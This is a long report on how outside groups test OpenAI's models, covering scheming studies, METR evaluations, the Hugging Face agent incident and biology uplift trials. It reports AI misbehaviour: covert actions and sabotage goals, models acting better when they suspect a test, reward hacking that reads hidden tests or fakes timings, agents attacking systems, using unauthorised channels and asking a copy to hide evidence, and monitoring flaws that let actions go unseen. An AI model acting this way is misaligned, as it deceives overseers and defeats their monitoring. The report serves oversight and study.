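METR, an American non-profit, measures how much AI systems can do without supervision. It has worked on OpenAI's models since GPT‑4 in March 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports that cover OpenAI models, all produced in partnership with a developer. METR has also produced three reports without the developers' help, all on Chinese models that anyone can download.

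Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests AI models for scheming. Its *Scheming research* lists 12 assessments of OpenAI models between August 2024 and July 2026. In most of them, Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, or no more likely to do so than earlier models, but some findings were unflattering. In February 2026, for example, Apollo found that GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a programming model, was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research and outperformed people on the same tasks.

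SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and OpenAI has used its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical virology. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tested whether o3 could find and exploit weaknesses in software, avoid detection and carry out a simulated attack on a network.

Government institutes tested some of the same areas. The US institute, now called CAISI, tested o3's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. UK AISI tested both of those, as well as chemistry, the model's ability to act on its own and an early version of its safeguards, as OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute.

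UK AISI has also helped to improve the safeguards. From May 2025 it tried to get ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5 to give biological information that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI would fix a weakness and the institute would try again, and the two met roughly every week, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Special configurations and non-public resources helped the institute find failures that an ordinary attacker would struggle to reproduce. This is a good way to make a product safer, but it means that the institute is partly judging its own work when it says how strong the finished safeguards are.

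Testers do not cover every model. METR lists no report on GPT‑5.2, GPT‑5.3‑Codex, GPT‑5.4 or GPT‑5.5, all of which Apollo assessed, and none on GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI may not have asked METR to test them, or METR may have chosen to work on something else.

### What the agreements allow

| Tester | Access disclosed | Time disclosed | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Reasoning traces and a version of GPT‑5.6 Sol without guardrails | Three weeks for o3 | Declines payment but accepts free use of models | Own reports, with OpenAI's approval for GPT‑5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol |
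| Apollo Research | Reasoning traces and near-final models | Four months planned for its embedded team | Offered by OpenAI | Own reports after OpenAI's review |
| SecureBio | Models with and without safeguards | Not announced | Offered by OpenAI | Subject to OpenAI's approval before a model's release |
| Irregular | Models with and without safeguards | Not announced | Offered by OpenAI | Own report on GPT‑5 after OpenAI's review |
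| UK AISI | Special configurations and non-public resources | Repeated tests from May 2025 | None announced | Some findings in system cards |
| CAISI | Early and near-final versions of o3 | Not announced | None announced | Some findings in system cards |

For GPT‑5, OpenAI let organisations testing cybersecurity and biology try versions of the model with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how dangerous a model would be if the safeguards failed, and comparing the two sets of results shows how well the safeguards work. For example, a model might complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks without safeguards and only 5 with them. OpenAI gave several other organisations the model's reasoning traces.

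Testers also have reason to keep OpenAI from storing their questions, which could end up in the training data and so be used to train the next model before it is tested on them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it would not store testers' conversations if they asked, but that this was not always technically possible for unreleased models. It also gave testers of o3 a higher query limit than ordinary customers had.

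OpenAI's right of approval covers only tests done before a model's release, so testers can publish freely on a model that is already public. A tester could therefore repeat her 100 hacking tasks after the release and publish the result of 5 without asking. She could not do this with the result of 60, because OpenAI does not release the version without safeguards. OpenAI has the final say over its system cards, but it shows testers any summary of their work before publishing it.

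One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published ends the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI gives a tester the information, except for trade secrets. Under that term, a tester would have been free by June 2026 to discuss what she had learned about GPT‑4o. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester who thinks her contract is too restrictive may need OpenAI's permission to explain why.

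OpenAI's control over METR's reports grew as METR saw more. In its August 2025 report on GPT‑5, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, unlike any other report on METR's website at the time. In return, METR could use AI to search GPT‑5's reasoning for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". Those answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). It makes sense for lawyers to check such a report for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff should approve it, since their job is to protect the company's reputation.

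OpenAI was more open about disagreements over gpt-oss, the downloadable model whose testing method it had asked outsiders to criticise. It listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. METR published its own summary of the review in October 2025.

### The scheming study with Apollo

Apollo and OpenAI went beyond pre-release testing in September 2025, when they published a joint study of whether training can stop a model from scheming. Today's models cannot carry out elaborate schemes, so the researchers measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. For example, a model might find a serious error in its own accounts and leave it out of its report.

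OpenAI and Apollo both describe the study as a collaboration. They built the test environments together, and OpenAI also credits the collaboration with developing and stress-testing the training method. But the method adapted deliberative alignment, which OpenAI already used, and the models they trained were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Apollo had published its own tests for scheming the previous December. The two organisations published the results together, so Apollo was a co-author of the research rather than an outside evaluator.

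In deliberative alignment, researchers train a model to read written rules and reason about them before it acts. Here the rules prohibited covert actions and required the model to be open about problems. The researchers also included examples of ordinary requests so the model would not become too cautious to be useful. They then ran 26 kinds of test in more than 180 environments, most quite unlike the training examples, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

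The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Some of the remaining failures were serious, and in some the model quoted the rules correctly but still broke them.

Unfortunately, the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. This could make the training look much more effective than it was. Imagine a model that takes covert actions in 10 per cent of trials when it thinks nobody is checking, and never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20 per cent of trials, its overall rate is 8 per cent:

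0.8 × 10% = 8%

Now suppose that training makes it suspect a test in 80 per cent of trials and has no other effect:

0.2 × 10% = 2%

Its covert actions have fallen by three-quarters, but it would behave exactly as before with a user it trusted not to be a tester.

The researchers edited the models' reasoning to check whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them rarer. Awareness of the test therefore explains part of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't tell us how much would survive in ordinary use.

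They also gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT‑5" and then applied the safety training. The model mostly stopped pursuing the goal, but the researchers could get it to resume with carefully written prompts. In another experiment, they trained a model on performance alone after it had completed the safety training. Covert actions increased again, which is worrying because a developer may keep training a model for performance long after its safety training.

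OpenAI published these weaknesses alongside the favourable results, and acknowledged that the results depend on being able to read and trust a model's reasoning. Apollo has continued to ask whether better behaviour in tests means better behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026 it reported that the reinforcement learning that developers use on commercial models makes those models more inclined to seek whatever they believe their grader rewards.

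### METR's three estimates for GPT‑5.6 Sol

OpenAI mainly provided access for METR's evaluation of GPT‑5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), it shared the final model, the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual guardrails. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire on risk. METR ran its own tests and wrote its own report.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon. It gives a model software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, and usually a lower chance on longer tasks.

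GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated too often for this to work. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it submitted unfinished work containing an exploit that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to mark it.

METR then had to decide how to score the cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent (four out of seven) if METR discards the tasks on which the model cheated. Tasks of this length fall outside the model's 50 per cent time horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

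The choice made an enormous difference for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work, because METR had no data on several of the longest tasks after it discarded the attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

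METR still concluded that GPT‑5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Those are sensible grounds, but they mean METR's most important conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's own data.

METR also found the model's bad behaviour reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Since OpenAI had noticed these, METR thought the company would probably notice something worse. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection, and would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out.

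OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

OpenAI let METR publish that the model cheated more than any comparable one, which is encouraging evidence that OpenAI does not use its power of approval to remove everything embarrassing. The report doesn't show what OpenAI would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

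### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from six months for GPT‑4 to days for its newest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper's sources said that the cut affected both OpenAI's staff and outside groups, and that testing had become less thorough. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* called this "reckless" and said that more powerful models called for more caution.

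OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that at least one outside tester had continuous access to o3, one of the models at issue, for more than two weeks. METR had three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. The shorter and longer figures may both be right, because a tester could have had several weeks with early versions of o3 but only a few days with the one that OpenAI was about to release. Or other testers may have had less time than METR.

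METR had three weeks to test o3, which was enough to find the model cheating in about 1 to 2 per cent of its attempts. In one test of how fast its code ran, o3 replaced the program's clock with one that showed very short times. But three weeks is far less than the six months of testing that GPT‑4 reportedly got, and testers need more time now than in 2023 because models can work on a single task for hours.

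METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Giving testers more time just before release would not solve that problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the main model involved had never been released.

### What investigators could see after the Hugging Face attack

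OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another American safety non-profit, to study the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) announced the investigation on 29 July and said the work would inform its own technical report. The day before, METR had proposed that independent researchers would ideally investigate the most serious incidents themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would try to establish what had motivated the agents and how training had produced those motives.

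OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to a METR passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could talk to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw reasoning. Nearly all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

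In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) lists other questions outside the agreement, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI had the most to lose on these questions. To judge whether the company had been careless, an outsider would have to rely largely on OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

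They could not question the main model either. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and restricted its own researchers' access too. To get through so many transcripts in a few days, the investigators relied heavily on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5 per cent of the activity. Its summaries were sometimes too favourable to the agents. In one case, according to readers who quoted the full report beneath *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, a model described a malicious code change without making clear that the change was deceptive.

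OpenAI gave the investigators more freedom over publication. They released a 91-page report, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of the models it used, which METR put at about $400,000 at OpenAI's prices.

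Some readers on LessWrong refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI had set the scope, could redact the text and could leave METR out of the next investigation. One wanted investigators with the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's permission to examine a crash. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit and then invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate. This suggests OpenAI was willing to help answer questions within the scope it had set.

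### The embedded assessments

METR and Redwood were also trying out a different kind of access, in which one researcher from each looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. From 21 July to 11 August, the two researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and the computers they used stayed in the building.

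The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to escape its restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

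OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had agreed not to reveal what it redacted. Secrecy is easier to defend here than for most tests, because a full description of the flaws might help an attacker or even a future model. But readers of this summary couldn't see where important information was missing, as they could in the Hugging Face report.

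In September, after the pilot but before its results were public, Altman promised outside assessors "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can restrict the evidence that Apollo publishes |
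| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed | The first assessment covers a single training run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's project is much larger than the summer pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They can query intermediate versions of models and examine training data, code and records of what the training rewarded. This should let them investigate whether training encouraged a model to scheme, which nobody could establish from the finished model alone. But OpenAI and Apollo must agree in advance on the models, periods and claims to examine. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical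 difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Apollo will publish two reports and can reach its own conclusions, but it can report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to thezvi. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo must also send any follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. These rules may well make employees hesitate to share bad news.

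METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misaligned behaviour. When the agreements became public, OpenAI and METR were still negotiating the scope of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI seems not to have disclosed what, if anything, it pays the four. METR accepts no compensation for such work and reported in August, in its *Updates*, that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The other three may be taking money, since OpenAI's policy is to offer it to all its assessors. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. According to thezvi, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire will still publish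 some of what it learns, but its work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an assessment of it.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers said the company had retreated from Altman's promise. One, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside safety researchers. They are hardly neutral, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew what outsiders could see.

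OpenAI has good reasons to be careful. AI companies worry that assessors could carry secrets to competitors, and outside testers have had security problems. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The same month, OpenAI reported that Irregular had accidentally let models reach the internet during hacking tests that were supposed to be isolated. These are arguments for supervised visits and secure computers, which the summer pilot already used, but not for having assessors talk mostly to employees whom OpenAI has approved.

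OpenAI has therefore kept only part of the pledge. The four organisations are credible and most will see far more than testers could in 2025, but the projects are temporary and the access falls well short of an employee's. None of the first projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main purpose of having assessors inside a company. Transluce may come closest. Its initial six-week project covers only the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but the two plan a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also examine how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

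## What did the work with Los Alamos on biological risk find?

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre in New Mexico, tested whether ChatGPT could help people with no laboratory experience carry out a real biological experiment. Those who had ChatGPT did slightly better than those who had only the internet, but only ten people took part, so luck could easily explain the difference. The study is unusual among OpenAI's outside safety work because Los Alamos paid for it.

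Most tests of biological risk, including SecureBio's virology questions, take place on a screen. They can't show how much a good answer helps someone who has never worked in a laboratory, because a person can know every step of a procedure and still carry it out wrong. OpenAI's own study of GPT‑4 had this limitation. It found a "mild uplift" in getting information about biological threats, but only on written tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*.

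### From voice and video to text

When the two organisations announced the partnership in July 2024, OpenAI (2024) planned to study GPT‑4o, including voice features it had not yet released. Users would be able to show the model their equipment through a camera and ask aloud what to do next. Experts and novices would attempt standard laboratory tasks as harmless substitutes for more dangerous work.

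OpenAI's announcement focused on helping scientists as well as on risk. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) put more emphasis on the threat. It said one reason for the study was that nobody had tested whether such models make it easier for non-experts to create a biological weapon, but its description of the planned tests mentioned only experts.

The pilot that the laboratory published in December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was narrower. It tested only novices, who typed their questions to ChatGPT o1. The plan may always have been to start with novices, since Axios had described the initial experiment as one for unskilled people. The researchers don't explain what happened to the plan to test experts. That plan was worth keeping, because a comparison with trained biologists would have shown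 how far ChatGPT closes the gap between a beginner and a professional.

They say they gave up on voice and video because the first volunteers found the interface distracting and mostly fell back on written instructions. Some were annoyed by the voice or by the AI's frequent questions, and it was difficult to set up a camera with a good view of the work. The model also kept giving instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A technician would ignore this, but a beginner might waste a long time looking for the button.

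ChatGPT o1 with "deep research", a mode that searches the web at length before answering, seemed to fix these problems, but its answers were so long that volunteers lost time looking for the part they needed. Switching to it probably gave the novices a better assistant, but left open one of OpenAI's original questions, whether a model that can see and hear helps more than one that only writes. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect voice and vision to be essential for a future laboratory assistant, and they partly blame the unpolished interface for the trouble their volunteers had.

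### Ten volunteers and a harmless task

The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Los Alamos's ethics board approved the study in advance.

Each volunteer had three days to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The laboratory supplied the materials and equipment, kept the volunteers apart and monitored them for safety. Each day's work depended on the success of the previous day's, and anyone who failed could try again.

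| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These counts come from the paper's table of individual results, because its text is inconsistent. The text gives the internet group one extra success at the second attempt, while the table gives it two. One of those two people produced no detectable proinsulin, which may explain the discrepancy.

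One ChatGPT user also finished all three days on the first attempt but produced no detectable proinsulin. If only confirmed successes count, the most impressive comparison in the table falls from three against one to two against one.

Most of the failures happened on the second day. Six of the ten volunteers failed at the first attempt, one on the first day and five on the second. Everyone who reached the third day finished it. This breakdown is more useful to a developer than the overall success rate because it identifies the stage at which better advice would make the most difference.

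Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck. They might suggest how to word another question to ChatGPT, without giving away the next step, and they offered brief guidance before a second attempt. This suited a pilot, because the researchers wanted to watch people attempt as much of the procedure as possible, but a lone attacker would have no specialist to ask. The internet group failed more often at first and so may have received more help, which would have made ChatGPT's advantage look smaller than it was.

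### How little ten people can prove

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small experiments, shows how easily chance could have produced the result. Suppose ChatGPT made no difference, and the same four people would have finished at the first attempt whichever group they had joined. There are 210 equally likely ways to place those four among the ten volunteers. In 50 of them, three of the four end up in the ChatGPT group, and in another 5, all four do. The probability of a result at least as favourable to ChatGPT as the real one is therefore:

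p = (50 + 5) / 210 = 55/210 ≈ 0.26

Chance alone would produce such a result about 25% of the time, whereas scientists usually look for a probability below 5%. The other two rows of the table are weaker evidence, because the same calculation gives 50% for each.

A study this small could hardly have reached the usual standard for statistical significance. With one success in the internet group, all five ChatGPT users would have had to succeed, because four successes would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

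Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance. They call the results "consistent with" uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift. The researchers argue that studies of this kind shouldn't rely on significance tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather record in detail what people do and where they go wrong.

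Watching people closely revealed the imaginary red button, which a success rate would never have shown. That finding gave the researchers the idea that models could refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment, although this would also frustrate students. But detailed notes on ten people can't establish whether one group did better because of ChatGPT or because it happened to include more capable people, so a larger statistical study is still needed.

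By their own rule of thumb, the groups should be much larger. For an attacker with only a 1 per cent chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest giving the AI to at least 100 people, to catch successes that occur about once in 100 attempts. Even then, if each person had a 1 per cent chance of success, a group of 100 would have no successes more than a third of the time.

The task was also too easy to show much about ChatGPT's effect. Three of the five people without ChatGPT eventually finished, which left little room for it to improve on what people could do with the internet alone. The researchers suggest making future tasks harder, for example with time limits, and letting people attempt every stage even if they fail an earlier one. Such studies can take months, so the researchers also propose using a few large ones to design quicker tests that developers could run on each new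 model.

### Who paid for the pilot

Los Alamos paid for the pilot through its Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, and a fellowship at the laboratory supported the lead author. OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT, and two of its employees, Miles Wang and Tejal Patwardhan, gave technical advice. All four authors worked for the laboratory.

OpenAI therefore could not influence the researchers by threatening to withhold money. It could have stopped the early work on unreleased voice features by withdrawing access, but the final version would have been harder to stop because o1 was already on sale to the public.

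The laboratory was less independent in choosing the research question. OpenAI helped plan the research and intended it to follow the company's Preparedness Framework. Neither side seems to have disclosed whether OpenAI could review the paper before publication. The authors published the red-button problem and a weak result, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't make their findings look better than they were.

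Los Alamos might have done similar research without OpenAI. A White House executive order had already asked the Energy Department's national laboratories to help evaluate advanced AI models, and Los Alamos had set up a group to study AI risks. OpenAI probably had more influence on which model the researchers tested than on whether they tested one.

### Did it influence OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent?

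On 17 July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology, the first time it had done so for a release. The High threshold is about whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, a question close to the one Los Alamos had been studying.

OpenAI could have known the pilot's results in time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) summarised the findings on 2 July and claimed they showed ways AI can improve novices' skills, for good or ill. The claim was stronger than the data supported. OpenAI's advisers on the study may have heard the results earlier. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had mentioned the work with Los Alamos and predicted that future models would reach the High level.

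However, there is no sign that the pilot affected the decision. OpenAI did not list the pilot among the biology evaluations in the agent's system card. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive proof that the agent had crossed the threshold, but reasoned that earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that a series of small improvements could take a model past it.

Its evidence was mixed and came mainly from written tests and expert opinion. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the agent scored below the 42 per cent median for scientists with doctorates. On a set of virology questions, every model tested beat the human average of 40 per cent. Seven specialists also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but that beginners would still need practical skill and judgment. Some of its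 mistakes could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

A stronger result from Los Alamos would have been useful evidence about practical skill, but only for o1, an older model. Helping five people make a harmless protein with o1 is very different from helping someone make a weapon with a newer agent. A clear success would also have been awkward for OpenAI, because o1 was already public and the company rated even its successor, o3, below High.

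OpenAI had in any case decided not to wait for laboratory studies, and in June it was already putting safeguards in place while it invested in more studies. This was sensible, since a false alarm mainly leaves some biologists with less detailed answers, while a missed danger could kill many people. As a result, though, studies like the pilot check OpenAI's judgment after it has acted.

### A trial with 153 people

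In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They tested 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave 77 of them the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and let the other 76 use the internet without AI.

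Unlike the Los Alamos volunteers, these novices had no specialist to help them when they got stuck. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Their main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

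| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did worse by one person on the main measure. Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and that row excludes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers compared several outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result could be due to chance.

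AI did seem to help people make progress. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group got that far. From the pooled results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed at a task without AI, about 28 would succeed with it, but the number could be anywhere from 15 to 52.

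Between the second and eighth weeks, novices who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Beginners may learn more from watching a skilled person than from reading an explanation, which fits the specialists' view that practical skill remains a barrier.

The trial was far bigger than the pilot but had the opposite problem, because its central tasks were too hard. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete them. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. AI's benefit was clearest in growing cells, which was neither too easy nor too hard. The AI group also managed this about six days sooner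 on average.

Together, the two studies make a modest benefit more likely than a dramatic one, at least for the models of 2025. The pilot's success rate at the first attempt was three times as high with ChatGPT as without it, which is above the top of the trial's plausible range. That result was probably due to chance in a small sample, though the two studies also used different tasks and models. Novices may get more help from later models, or after practice at asking the right questions. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

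### Who paid for the trial

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the trial. Sentinel Bio is a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study that the Forum and Sentinel Bio were funding together.

OpenAI may have funded part of the trial indirectly, through the Forum or its AI Safety Fund. The trial's researchers credit the Forum but don't specify whether the money came from that fund. Either way, OpenAI would have been one of several contributors.

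The researchers thanked staff at six AI companies, including Lama Ahmad and two colleagues at OpenAI, for helping to design and run the study. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, which almost certainly required the developers' cooperation.

The funders had no authority over the trial's design, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. This gave the Forum, an association of AI companies, some say in whether a study of its members' products was published. The two funders were well short of a majority, since the researchers thanked ten board members.

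The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, which made interference harder. If AI had had a large and alarming effect on that outcome, neither they nor their funders could easily have presented a different one as the main result. They also made their analysis code public.

### GPT‑5 and Red Queen Bio

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT‑5 tried to improve a method that trained biologists already use to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. GPT‑5 suggested changes, scientists tested them on harmless material, and GPT‑5 used the results to suggest more. The scientists gave it no ideas of their own.

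The improved method produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which by itself raised the yield 36-fold. GPT‑5's more original idea, combining two proteins in a way OpenAI believed was new, raised it 2.6-fold. OpenAI doesn't expect that idea to replace the standard method for most purposes.

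The scientists first tried each suggestion only once, and many of the most promising ones did less well when retested. They repeated the experiments three times for the final figures. The bigger weakness is that no biologists worked on the same problem without GPT‑5. A good technician with as many attempts might also have found the change in handling, so the study doesn't show how much GPT‑5 added to human expertise.

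The start-up also helped build a robot that could carry out the procedure from written instructions. The robot achieved nearly the same relative improvement as people, but grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. If such robots improve, they could supply some of the practical skill that the novices in the other two studies lacked.

OpenAI intended the experiment to inform its assessments of biological risk. The company had already decided to treat GPT‑5's reasoning model as High risk, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*, so the experiment came too late to affect that decision. The experiment was also good publicity, and OpenAI presented it as a sign of how AI could speed up science.

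OpenAI had a financial interest in its partner, Red Queen Bio. A month earlier it had led a $15 million funding round for the start-up, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2025), which advised Red Queen Bio, confirmed the deal. OpenAI did not mention the investment when it published the GPT‑5 results. It had also invested in Valthos, another biosecurity company, in October.

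It should have done so, because both companies stood to gain from an impressive result. OpenAI wants scientists to see its models as useful, and Red Queen Bio develops defences against biological threats that AI makes worse, so a more capable model makes its work look more urgent. The results may be sound, and the scientists checked the copied DNA by sequencing it. But the experiment was much closer to OpenAI's own research than the Los Alamos pilot was, and other laboratories should repeat it before anyone relies on the results.

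### Models for the national laboratories

OpenAI's other agreements with the national laboratories are mainly about using its models for science and security. In early 2025 it agreed to give about 15,000 scientists access to the models and to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The scientists would use the models to protect the power grid, study diseases and investigate basic physics, among other things.

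The agreement also covered work on securing nuclear weapons and reducing the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI employees with security clearances would review some of the laboratories' uses of the company's models and advise on AI safety.

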